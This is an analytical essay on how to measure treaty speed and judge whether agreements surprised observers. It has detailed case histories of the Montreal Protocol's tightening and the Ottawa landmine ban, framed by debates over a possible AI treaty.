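# International agreements that arrived faster than observers expected

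## How treaty speed is measured and what counts as a surprise

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Most treaties take years to negotiate and longer still to come into effect, but a few are usually cited as having come sooner, or gone further, than most observers had thought possible. In 1987, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 banned anti-personnel landmines, although the largest military powers refused to join. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, in the middle of a civil war. The Paris Agreement on climate change became binding in 2016, less than a year after negotiators finished its text.

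Agreements that arrived faster than expected are also cited in the debate over artificial intelligence. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal by more than 300 prominent figures for international prohibitions on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, responds to doubts about feasibility by listing precedents that include the Montreal, landmine and chemical weapons treaties. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban, argue similarly from nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, makes the inference most plainly in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). He concedes that Washington has little appetite for international cooperation, then replies that people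 said the same about nuclear nonproliferation.

Others draw less from the history. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper on the global governance of AI, cites the Montreal Protocol only as evidence that swift action is "sometimes possible". In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk proposing a treaty to do so, the speaker presents the precedents as a sign that governments have done similar things "to some extent", and warns against treating the proposal as routine. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, is more sceptical, citing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Four years of reasonable argument after the First World War had failed to stop the race to build warships. States signed only once Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more naval power.

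The number of new agreements also varies from decade to decade. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new arms agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, so a forecast for the 2000s based on the previous decade would have been far too high. A past surprise can support a forecast about AI only if we know how long the agreement took and what people expected at the time, and both are harder to establish than they look.

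### The life of a treaty

A treaty usually starts with a mandate, which is a decision to open negotiations. For environmental treaties, this decision has mostly come from the Governing Council of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), according to *Experiences from Environmental Treaty Negotiations* (Kummer Peiry, 2021), a survey that draws partly on its author's own work in such talks. When many governments doubt that they need a treaty, they often set up one group to study the question and only later another to write the text. Negotiators generally decide by consensus, even where the rules allow a vote, so a small group of states or a single powerful one can block the outcome.

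Adoption ends the negotiation. DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, defines it as the formal act by which the negotiating parties establish the form and content of a treaty. Adoption alone creates no legal duties. Signature creates limited ones, as Palitha Kohona, a former head of the UN Treaty Section, explained in IPS's *Arms Trade Treaty May Take Years to Be Legally Binding* (2013). A state consents to the treaty's full duties by ratification, often after its parliament approves, or by accession, the usual route for a state that did not sign. Those duties take effect at entry into force, the date on which the treaty becomes binding on the states that have ratified it. Compliance then refers to whether parties do what the treaty requires, and amendment to how they change or tighten it.

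How quickly a treaty enters into force after adoption depends largely on its entry threshold, the number or kind of ratifications it needs. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) gives a wide range of examples. A 1967 protocol on refugees needed six states, and the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty. A 2006 agreement on tropical timber needed governments holding set shares of votes and imports. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs every state on a specified list, so any one of them can keep it out of force by not ratifying.

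Negotiators choose the ratification threshold knowing that it affects how soon a treaty can take effect. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, needed 50 ratifications. Katherine Prizeman, who followed the talks for the group Global Action to Prevent War, told IPS that earlier drafts had set the figure at 65. Some states had also wanted to require ratification by the ten largest exporters. Supporters wanted a low threshold because they feared the treaty would stall as the test ban had. The treaty's later speed was therefore partly a result of its drafting, which lowered the threshold and did not require any large arms exporter to ratify.

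Treaties that need few ratifications do not always enter into force quickly. In *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, a table from the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, the 1992 UN climate convention needed 50 ratifications and took 1.86 years from adoption to entry into force. The Convention on Cybercrime needed five and took 2.12 years. A 2005 convention on which courts hear international disputes needed only two and was still not in force when the group compiled the table.

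Each pair of stages thus has its own speed, and researchers have tended to study these speeds separately. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose measure negotiation time, from the start of talks to their conclusion, for 88 regional trade agreements. In *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, Onderco and Vignoli (2025) study ratification delay between 1976 and 2020. A finding about negotiation time need not hold for ratification delay. Negotiators can finish a text quickly by keeping it vague on the hard disputes, and parliaments may then take years to ratify it. Conversely, the chemical weapons talks were very long, yet Syria's accession took only weeks.

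Strengthening a treaty has its own speed, which can fall as more states join. Some amendments need acceptance by a fixed share of the parties, such as two thirds. In these cases, according to the United Nations, the Secretary-General counts all current parties, including states that joined after the amendment was adopted. Each new member can therefore raise the number of acceptances required. Many amendments also bind only the states that accept them, so a treaty can be stricter for some of its parties than for others.

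### Where the clock starts

The choice of starting date matters at least as much as the choice of end date, as Kummer Peiry's account of the mercury treaty shows. Scientists began to document the harm that methylmercury does to the developing brain in the 1950s. UNEP ordered a global assessment in 2001. Norway and Switzerland proposed a treaty in 2003, Switzerland tried again in 2007 with three co-sponsors, and negotiations opened in 2010. Governments adopted the Minamata Convention in 2013, three years after negotiations opened, ten after the first proposal and about sixty after the first research.

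Even the start date of negotiations can be unclear. The Nagoya Protocol, which covers access to genetic resources and the sharing of profits from them, was adopted in 2010. States set up an expert panel on the subject in 1998, a group to write voluntary guidelines in 2000 and a group to negotiate the protocol in 2005, so the talks lasted twelve years if counted from 1998 or five if counted from 2005. Formal talks may also be short because they followed long preparation. Before negotiations opened on the Rotterdam Convention, which covers trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides, a voluntary scheme with similar rules had been running for ten years.

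Advocates of quick action on AI tend to measure treaty speed from a late starting date. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from the French Center for AI Safety, describes fast agreements as going "from credible threat to global treaty in under 2.5 years". This measure depends on when the threat became credible, which is usually easier to decide in hindsight. The Montreal Protocol qualifies as fast by this measure only if the threat became credible in 1985 or later, although research on ozone depletion goes back to the early 1970s.

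The Arms Trade Treaty shows how far apart honest counts can be:

- Amnesty International's *Arms Trade Treaty marks historic breakthrough for human rights after two-decade campaign* (2014) counts from the start of campaigning and arrives at more than twenty years.
- A witness before Canada's parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, placed the first discussions between 2000 and 2002. Ten more years of work followed, then intensive negotiations in 2012 and 2013.
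- The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 2 April 2013 and it entered into force on 24 December 2014, according to UNRCPD's *UN officials hail entry into force of landmark global arms trade treaty* (2014). That makes a little under 21 months.
- Oxfam (2014) counts from the opening for signature and gets 18 months.

All of these figures are correct. Amnesty was praising campaigners for their long persistence, while Oxfam wanted to show how much political support the treaty had, so each measured the time in the way that suited its point.

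The right starting point for measuring treaty speed depends on the question. Counting from the negotiating mandate shows how quickly governments can write a text once they have decided to. For a problem on which governments have not yet agreed to negotiate, that count omits the stage before the mandate, where much of the uncertainty lies. Some proposals never get past that stage. Kummer Peiry names forest protection and land-based marine pollution as areas where treaty talks never opened, despite support from international bodies, and where governments settled for non-binding guidelines.

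According to IEADB's *Definitions*, the International Environmental Agreements Database records signed agreements, including those that never entered into force, but leaves out declarations, codes of conduct and other non-binding texts. Talks that produced no treaty have no entry. Because of this selection on the outcome, an average speed calculated from the database describes only the talks that succeeded. The database also counts each amendment as an agreement, which can make lawmaking look fast. Its marine pollution series, for example, lists a 1954 agreement and three sets of amendments before the 1973 convention that replaced the 1954 agreement.

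### What makes a surprise

A positive surprise is an agreement that came sooner, or went further, than forecasts made beforehand. A fast treaty is therefore not necessarily a surprising one. In a statement quoted in Global Issues' *Arms Trade Treaty Gains Momentum with 50th Ratification* (2014), the Control Arms coalition called the Arms Trade Treaty "one of the fastest arms agreements to move toward entry into force". The coalition was comparing the treaty with other treaties, which is a comparison with a base rate (how often or how quickly similar events usually happen). Determining whether the treaty also surprised anyone requires a dated forecast, meaning a prediction recorded before the outcome.

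In the week after the vote on the Arms Trade Treaty, IPS gathered a few predictions of when it would enter into force. Prizeman thought it "very likely" that this would take less than five years. Kohona said the date was difficult to predict, and recalled that the test ban treaty was still not in force 17 years after its adoption. The Arms Trade Treaty entered into force in under 21 months. That fits Prizeman's forecast, but four years would have fitted it too, and she did not say how likely she thought 21 months was. On this evidence the treaty was fast, but there is too little to say with confidence that it was faster than observers expected.

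Neither forecaster was neutral. Prizeman worked for a group that favoured disarmament, and Kohona was the ambassador of Sri Lanka, which had abstained. Their forecasts also concern only one stage, and a forecast has to be compared with the event it was about. In the same article, Widney Brown of Amnesty International called ratification by the United States unlikely, and a quick entry into force does not refute that.

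Where nobody wrote down a prediction, other records from the time can help, such as official deadlines and treaty texts. Kummer Peiry lists five environmental negotiations that had deadlines, and only the Rotterdam talks ran over. Sponsors may have set a deadline in hope, but a treaty that met it can hardly have astonished them. In the test ban treaty, the drafters specified that it could not enter into force until at least two years after it opened for signature. They evidently thought an early start was possible enough to guard against, so the long wait since then is a surprise in the other direction.

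Later recollection is the weakest of these sources because memory can err in either direction. People who know the outcome may feel that they saw it coming, while negotiators and campaigners have reason to remember the odds against them as longer than they were. Miotti's remark about nonproliferation is of this type, since it gives no forecaster or date.

A simple grading keeps these kinds of evidence apart.

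| Grade | What the evidence is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | A dated forecast that names a stage and gives a date or a probability | Prizeman in IPS, April 2013: in force in less than five years |
| Moderate | A record from the time with no date or probability, or an official deadline | Kohona in IPS: difficult to tell |
| Weak | A recollection after the outcome | Miotti in 2026, on what people once said about nonproliferation |
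| None | The speed of the treaty by itself | Control Arms in Global Issues: among the fastest arms agreements |

The grade measures how well the evidence shows what observers expected. It does not determine whether the outcome was a surprise, as Prizeman's forecast shows. Several forecasters who agree are stronger evidence than one, particularly if they had no stake in the result.

### Three explanations

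When an agreement does beat expectations, one explanation is that observers have status-quo bias. They overestimate the chance that things will stay as they are, and so underestimate how quickly governments can move. If so, forecasts of an AI treaty are probably too low. Another explanation is that the agreements were easy, either because they required little that states would not have done anyway or because the states that mattered most stayed outside. In that case, they are a poor guide to a treaty that would seriously constrain the United States and China. It may also be that people retell the surprises and forget the treaties that came late or never came. Forecasts as a whole would then have been about right and need no correction. More than one of these explanations can be true, even of the same treaty.

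## The Montreal Protocol and its faster phase-out dates

The Montreal Protocol restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals that destroy stratospheric ozone, which screens out most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. That light causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Chemists working for General Motors identified CFCs as refrigerants in 1928. The chemicals seemed close to ideal because they are nonflammable, noncorrosive and barely toxic. By the 1980s, companies used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and plastic foam, and to clean electronic circuits.

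There is much better evidence that the later tightening of the treaty beat expectations than that its adoption did.

### From hypothesis to treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where they break up and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Manufacturers paid for full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), a history by people who worked on the phase-out. Many American consumers stopped buying CFC sprays anyway, and in 1978 the United States banned non-essential uses of CFCs in aerosols. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also passed bans, but most of Europe kept using CFC sprays.

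UNEP's Governing Council decided in 1982 to prepare a convention on the ozone layer. Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, recalled in his speech *Facing a Distant Threat* that the working group met seven times in three years. In March 1985 states adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling each spring to about 40% below its level in the 1960s. Negotiators met in Geneva in December 1986 to write a protocol with limits. They adopted it in Montreal on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989.

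| Counting from | To adoption | To entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Molina and Rowland's paper, 1974 | about 13 years | about 14½ years |
| Vienna Convention, March 1985 | just under 2½ years | about 3¾ years |
| Ozone hole paper, May 1985 | 28 months | about 3½ years |
| Start of the Geneva talks, December 1986 | 9½ months | 25 months |

Montreal's nine and a half months look less astonishing when earlier work on the same text is included. In March 1985, Malone told Secretary of State George Shultz in *Action Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State* that a protocol to cut CFC emissions was already being negotiated under an authorisation from November 1982. Adoption came almost five years after that authorisation. *Global environmental politics*, an article in *Environmental Impact Assessment Review*, concludes that the negotiations worked but nations took too long to begin them.

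The ozone hole's role is also less clear than the dates suggest. "The hole changed everything," Rowland said on the day of adoption, in the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. Yet when the Geneva talks opened, two NASA scientists were still writing that nobody had established a clear link between pollution and the Antarctic losses, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Geneva meeting on ozone focuses efforts to set world standards*. The proof came in March 1988, after governments had signed. The plan to reach a treaty by 1987 also predated the hole's discovery. At Vienna, two months before the British paper appeared, governments authorised Tolba to call a conference "if possible in 1987" to adopt a protocol, according to the resolution on Overheid.nl, a Dutch government site. The hole did not create that timetable, but it probably made the issue harder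 for politicians to ignore.

### What people expected

Most claims that Montreal surprised observers go back to Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, told the US Senate that "few gamblers would have wagered" on success when the talks began. In a 2001 address to physicists, he said that few observers believed strong controls were possible, even during the negotiations. This is weak evidence on the grading used above, because he named no forecaster in either speech and was describing the odds against his own achievement.

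Records from the time are less pessimistic. Malone correctly predicted in March 1985 that the Vienna conference would not adopt a protocol, but he was looking only weeks ahead. The Vienna target of 1987 is moderate evidence of what governments thought feasible, and they met it with three months to spare. The Christian Science Monitor's reporter understood that an international action plan was due by April 1987, a deadline the treaty missed by five months.

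After the opening week in Geneva, the American delegation sent home a mixed report, the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients*. Only 25 governments had come, though UNEP had estimated 55. The European Community (EC), Japan and the Soviet Union seemed ready to move from their old positions, but the delegates could not tell how far. The EC, with Japanese support, wanted to postpone the next session from February to April, and the Soviet delegation wanted to wait until after June. The Americans still seemed cautiously hopeful, agreeing with a *Washington Post* editorial that "all the movement is in the right direction".

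By May 1987 the forecast had become specific. In *Ozone Protection Negotiations*, John Negroponte (1987), who ran the State Department's environmental bureau, told the acting secretary of state that the latest round had brought countries "within reach of agreement". He described a draft with a freeze, a 20% cut and a further 30% cut, and reported general agreement that the final protocol would probably look much like it. He also gave 14 to 16 September as the dates of the signing conference. This is close to a strong forecast, and it was right about both the cuts and the date.

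A week before adoption, the United States proposed that the treaty should not take effect until every country making at least 10% of the world's CFCs had ratified it. Diplomats warned that this could delay the treaty indefinitely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) replied that the government expected all the major producers to join anyway. Negotiators settled on requiring ratification by eleven parties accounting for two thirds of world consumption. The final act in UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) records the EC's promise at the adoption ceremony that its members would ratify the parent convention in time for the protocol to start on 1 January 1989. The protocol entered into force on that day.

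None of these forecasters thought a treaty was unlikely. But most of them were American officials who wanted one, and European or Japanese industry may have expected something different. The dated record shows at most that informed people were unsure in late 1986 how strict a protocol would be, and that from May 1987 insiders expected roughly the protocol they got. The remaining surprise was that the US government came close to abandoning its own position.

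### Opposition abroad and in the Reagan administration

The EC led the resistance, following the position of a few chemical companies, chiefly Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in Germany. Benedick recalled finding an official EC instruction on Atochem's letterhead. Britain stopped paying for the Antarctic team that had found the ozone hole, and American chemical manufacturers, who wanted the uncertainty resolved one way or the other, made up the money. Japan had declared at Vienna that each country should decide for itself how to control CFC emissions. Many developing countries saw no reason to take part, and an Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution."

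Much of the argument between Europe and the United States was about trade. Robert Reinstein, a US trade official who negotiated the control article, described the dispute in an oral history published by ADST, an American diplomatic history association. The EC wanted to limit only production. It exported about 40% of its output, so it could have met a limit by exporting less, leaving importing countries to bear the shortage. The United States wanted to limit consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. Over dinner and beer, Reinstein and a friend from the European Commission agreed that the only solution was to limit both. Neither had authority to propose this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it.

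An exception made for the Soviet Union allowed a country to add the output of CFC plants already under construction to its 1986 baseline, provided that it finished them by the end of 1990 and kept its consumption below 0.5 kilograms per person.

Opposition in Washington predated the Vienna conference. In *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*, Wallis (1985) urged Shultz not to sign even the research convention, because it would open the way to international regulation. In early 1987 officials from the Interior Department, the budget office and several other agencies questioned the science again and opposed the second cut, of 30%. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and dark glasses.

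Opponents of CFC cuts faced several pressures. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for prompt cuts of at least half. After the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, a court had also ordered the EPA to propose CFC rules by December 1987 or justify having none. Without a treaty, American companies might therefore have had to make cuts that their foreign competitors would escape. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) describes an analysis that the president's Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical, added in May. The council estimated that a freeze and 20% cut would avoid about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. A further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives.

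President Reagan's advisers still disagreed when the decision reached him. The Domestic Policy Council's options memorandum of June 1987 recorded that only the State Department and the EPA wanted the second cut to happen automatically unless two thirds of the parties voted to stop it. Six other agencies wanted to require a majority vote in favour first, and three wanted no second cut scheduled at all. "Right now I don't have the answers," Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June. By 24 June he had initialled every option that State and the EPA preferred, "to the surprise even of insiders", according to an account quoted by the National Security Archive. Even odds on the 50% target would have been a reasonable forecast that spring, because the target depended on one person and most of his advisers had recommended something weaker.

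### How the treaty could tighten

The first controls applied to five CFCs. Parties had to freeze consumption at its 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it by 20% from July 1993 and by 50% from July 1998. For three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, they only had to freeze consumption, from 1992. Scholars dispute whether companies would have made the early cuts anyway. US Secretary of State George Shultz thought the first cut would be easy for the United States. In a letter of June 1987, now in the National Security Archive, he wrote that industry could make the 20% cut with existing products and processes. The next 30% would need new substitutes, and he thought eight to twelve years would be enough for companies to develop them.

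David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council called the result "only a half step". He put the net reduction at 35%, because industrialised countries could produce somewhat more than their limits in order to supply developing ones. But the negotiators had made later steps unusually easy to take. The 50% cut would go ahead unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing two thirds of consumption, chose to stop it. The treaty also scheduled regular reviews of the evidence. In 1988 Tolba organised four expert panels, on the science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and he let engineers from the industries that used CFCs sit on the technology panel.

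A panel's findings could become law quickly through an adjustment, which changes the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers and binds every party without new ratification. In December 1995, for example, the parties agreed a set of adjustments in Vienna. The UN gave formal notice on 5 February 1996, and most of the new limits bound all parties six months later, on 5 August, according to the notice in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* (1996). Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

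The trade article was meant to remove the advantage of staying outside the treaty. In Reinstein's example, a South Korean refrigerator manufacturer that kept using cheap CFCs could have undersold American companies that had paid to switch. The parties therefore agreed to ban trade in the chemicals with non-parties, to restrict trade in products containing them, which they would list later, and to study restrictions on goods made with CFCs, such as electronics. A non-party could escape these measures by showing that it had equivalent controls, but this exemption mattered only for Colombia. By Reinstein's account, every country eventually joined and the parties never had to impose the restrictions.

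Developing countries needed a reason to join as well as a penalty for staying out. The 1987 text let those that used little of the controlled chemicals per person delay the controls for ten years. That was not enough for the largest of them. India attended the Montreal conference only as an observer, and China did not sign there. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other technologies. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 it had become the first treaty ratified by every UN member.

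### The phase-out dates move forward

The parties met in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992, and brought the dates forward both times. The table gives the limits for industrialised countries as percentage cuts in consumption from the baseline.

| Agreement | CFCs in the 1987 treaty | Halons | Chemicals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | freeze 1989, 20% by 1993, 50% by 1998 | freeze 1992 | – |
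| London, 1990 | 50% by 1995, 85% by 1997, 100% by 2000 | 50% by 1995, 100% by 2000 | carbon tetrachloride: 100% by 2000; methyl chloroform: 100% by 2005 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% by 1994, 100% by 1996 | 100% by 1994 | hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs): cap from 1996, 100% by 2030; methyl bromide: freeze 1995 |
| Kigali, 2016 | no change | no change | hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs): 10% by 2019, 85% by 2036 |

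In five years the parties went from a plan to halve CFC use by 1998 to a plan to end it by 1996. In June 1987 Shultz thought the United States would need until some time between 1995 and 1999 to develop the substitutes for a 50% cut. At Copenhagen the parties required a complete phase-out at the early end of that range. The change went further and came sooner than the official American estimate, which is much firmer evidence of a positive surprise than any about the treaty's adoption.

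The scientists who knew the subject best forecast the faster phase-out better than the negotiators did. Benedick told the Senate that it came faster than the Montreal negotiators "could have dreamed possible", although the United States had originally asked for a 95% cut by the end of the century. Rowland was calling for a 95% cut "and soon" on the day of adoption, and Molina predicted that the case for much deeper cuts would become stronger in the near future.

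### Why the dates moved

New scientific findings explain some of the change. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere had already declined. Scientists could now also tie the Antarctic hole to CFCs. The models behind the 1987 targets had predicted neither the decline nor the hole, so future losses would probably be worse than negotiators had assumed. Six months later Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, called for a complete phase-out, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported.

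Industry's position changed at the same time, most visibly at DuPont, which made nearly a quarter of the world's CFCs. American companies had already softened before the talks, when the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 producers and users, accepted international controls in September 1986. But on the day governments adopted the treaty, DuPont still saw no need for mandatory cuts. Its spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that the company had spent $15 million looking for alternatives, which were five to seven years from production and would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. In March 1988 DuPont refused a request to stop making CFCs, then reversed its decision three weeks later, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*.

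Commercial interest in substitutes may explain why American industry did not fight the protocol. DuPont was ahead of ICI in developing them, and Reinstein thought the transatlantic dispute was partly a contest between companies that were ready to move into the new market and companies that were not. Thomas later told TIME that Reagan became more supportive once it was clear that there was business backing and a market for alternatives. The timing limits how much of this history substitutes can explain. DuPont had no finished product ready to sell, and its commitment to end production came six months after the treaty, within days of the Ozone Trends Panel's report.

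Benedick argued the reverse, that the treaty produced the technology. Governments made research into replacements profitable by making it certain that the CFC market would shrink. Some later events fit this well. Four months after Montreal, more than a thousand people attended a Washington conference on alternatives, where the telephone company AT&T announced a water-based way to clean electronics that was as effective as the CFC it replaced. Car makers jointly promised to use a new refrigerant, HFC-134a, before it had regulatory approval or was in commercial production. Andersen and colleagues say this promise gave chemical companies the confidence to invest long before the treaty would have forced them to.

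Technology also influenced regulation, most clearly in the case of halons. Testing and training with halon fire extinguishers caused 90% of halon emissions. Two members of the treaty's technical committee, one from the US Air Force and the other from the body that set American fire standards, organised the research needed to stop both practices. Electronics experts showed that ordinary water sprinklers could protect most equipment. The parties then agreed that halon production would end in 1994, two years before that of any other substance. In 1987 the parties had agreed only to a freeze on halons, because armed forces said they could not do without them.

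Regulation created a market, companies found that switching was easier than they had said, and their engineers reported this to the panels that advised on the next limits. Each round changed what governments thought they could ask for. Anyone forecasting from the technology of 1987 would have missed this, and DuPont's own products were a small part of the change. By 2017 only about 15% of the former uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had moved to other fluorinated gases. The rest had switched to different processes, contained the chemicals better or done without. Richard Smith, who led the US team in the London talks, concluded in *Climate Change Negotiations* (2010) that the process the 1987 agreement started mattered more than the agreement itself.

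The same process was much slower on HFCs. Companies had replaced CFCs with these gases because they do almost no harm to ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. By July 2016, talks on limiting them had "dragged on for seven years", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Climate talks push chemical ban* (2016). The parties agreed on the Kigali Amendment that October. Most developing countries have until 2045 to cut their use of HFCs by 80%, and a smaller group, including India, has until 2047 to cut it by 85%. Kigali relied on the same treaty, panels and fund as the earlier changes. But HFCs were a new class of chemical that the parties could control only by amendment, and the reason for controlling them was climate change, on which governments disagreed much more.

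Andersen and colleagues report that by 2017 the parties had phased out 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances. Ozone recovers more slowly because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. The international scientific assessment of October 2022 projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2040 for most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. A study in June 2024 found that atmospheric levels of HCFCs, the first generation of CFC substitutes, were also falling sooner than scientists had expected.

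## The Ottawa ban on anti-personnel landmines

The Ottawa Convention could take effect once any forty states had ratified it, whereas the Montreal Protocol needed large consumers of CFCs to ratify. The Ottawa Convention's sponsors wanted a complete ban quickly, and they got one by going ahead without the United States, Russia or China.

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person touches it or comes near it. Armies laid these mines in large numbers because they were cheap, and the mines kept killing people after the wars ended. In 1996 the usual estimates were 110 million mines in the ground and about 26,000 people killed or injured each year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Canada to Sponsor Global Ban on Land Mines by 2000*. Six non-governmental organisations had founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992 to press for a total ban.

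### Deadlock under consensus rules

Campaigners first worked through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that are excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its parties met in Vienna in September 1995 to strengthen the rules on mines, failed to agree, and met again in Geneva the following spring. Every decision needed consensus. According to the Institute for Policy Studies, an American research group, this allowed India and China to weaken the revised rules until they put almost no effective limits on mine use.

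In May 1996, the parties agreed to extend the existing restrictions to civil wars, prohibit mines that detectors cannot find, and require mines scattered from a distance to destroy themselves. But armies could still use other mines, and the new definition covered only mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. Naidoo and McMillin explained in *Towards Ottawa* (1997) that critics feared governments would claim some other primary purpose for mines they used against people.

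About 40 governments at Geneva favoured a total ban and 57 wanted only limits, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*. But only four states had backed language calling for a comprehensive ban, Wurst reported in *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*, an article from the summer of 1997.

The other official forum was the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which had 61 members and also worked by consensus. Some members opposed any ban on mines. Others would not discuss mines unless the conference also took up nuclear disarmament, which the United States resisted. In June 1997 the members appointed an Australian ambassador to consult on whether to negotiate, but the Syrian delegate had to leave the room so that nobody present would object.

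### From invitation to treaty

As the Geneva talks ended, Canada announced a separate meeting for governments that wanted a ban. Fifty states took part in Ottawa in October 1996, with 24 more observing, and the participants called for a treaty at the earliest possible date. The United States refused to accept a deadline, but on the last day Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, set one by inviting every government to return before the end of 1997 and sign a finished treaty. The negotiations that followed became known as the Ottawa Process.

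Austria wrote the drafts of the treaty. The table follows the chronology in *Commemorating the 20th Anniversary of the Negotiation, Adoption and Signing* (2017), a history by the treaty's own secretariat, the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 1996 | Austria circulates a first draft |
| February 1997 | 111 governments discuss it in Vienna, and a second draft follows in March |
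| April 1997 | 121 governments debate verification in Bonn, and a third draft follows in May |
| June 1997 | 97 governments pledge in Brussels to sign a ban by the end of the year |
| 18 September 1997 | The Oslo conference adopts the treaty |
| 3–4 December 1997 | 122 states sign in Ottawa |
| September 1998 | The fortieth state ratifies |
| 1 March 1999 | The treaty enters into force |

The treaty was adopted eleven and a half months after Axworthy's invitation and entered into force a little over seventeen months later. States ratified it quickly. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Ottawa Convention Ratifications* (1998) recorded Zimbabwe's June 1998 ratification as the twentieth, and twenty more states followed within three months. The treaty then required a wait of at least five months before it took effect. Adoption took almost five years if counted from the start of the ICBL's campaign.

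Governments changed their policies unusually fast during these months. Britain's new Labour government suspended the use of mines in May 1997, within weeks of taking office, and promised to destroy its stocks by 2005. Theorists call this kind of rush a norm cascade. Campaigners were closely involved in the negotiations throughout. The ICBL wrote its own draft treaty, parts of which Austria adopted, and at least four governments put a campaigner on their delegation at Oslo. Diana, Princess of Wales, who died the day before the Oslo conference opened, had drawn further attention to the issue by visiting mine victims in Angola and Bosnia.

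### What people predicted

Global Rift's blog article *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) says most diplomats had thought that nobody could write a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. *The Ottawa Process* (Collins, 1998) gives this some support. It quotes Canadian officials involved in the talks, who remembered that many diplomats questioned Axworthy's plan and that even many supporters of a ban were sceptical. Collins adds that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council had opposed the Ottawa Process as the way to reach a ban. But the officials were recalling these doubts after their own success, and the five members' opposition doesn't show that they expected the process to fail.

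The best dated forecast appeared in IPS's *Disarmament* (1996), which reported on 25 October 1996, less than three weeks after the invitation, that activists were confident of a total ban by December 1997. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch told a UN committee of campaigners, "we're going to have a ban, and we're going to have it soon". Robert Lawson of Canada's foreign ministry also thought the momentum was with the governments seeking a ban. Both men were working for the ban, so their confidence was partly advocacy, but the forecast gave a specific stage and date and was correct.

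Opponents focused on which countries would join. In autumn 1996 Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, said it was hard to imagine major producers joining a treaty they had not helped to write, and that a treaty without them would be "senseless". American officials similarly argued in January 1997 that a treaty would not stop the use or production of mines without Russia and China, which had said they would stay away, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Favors CD Negotiations To Achieve Ban on Landmines*. A White House directive therefore called the Conference on Disarmament the "most practical alternative".

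In July 1997 Ralph Earle, a senior American arms control official, conceded that talks at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva would take longer than the Ottawa Process, but predicted that they would produce a treaty covering the major producers, exporters and holders of mines. No such treaty followed. The sceptics had correctly expected Russia and China to stay out of the Ottawa treaty, but they misjudged which forum could produce an agreement.

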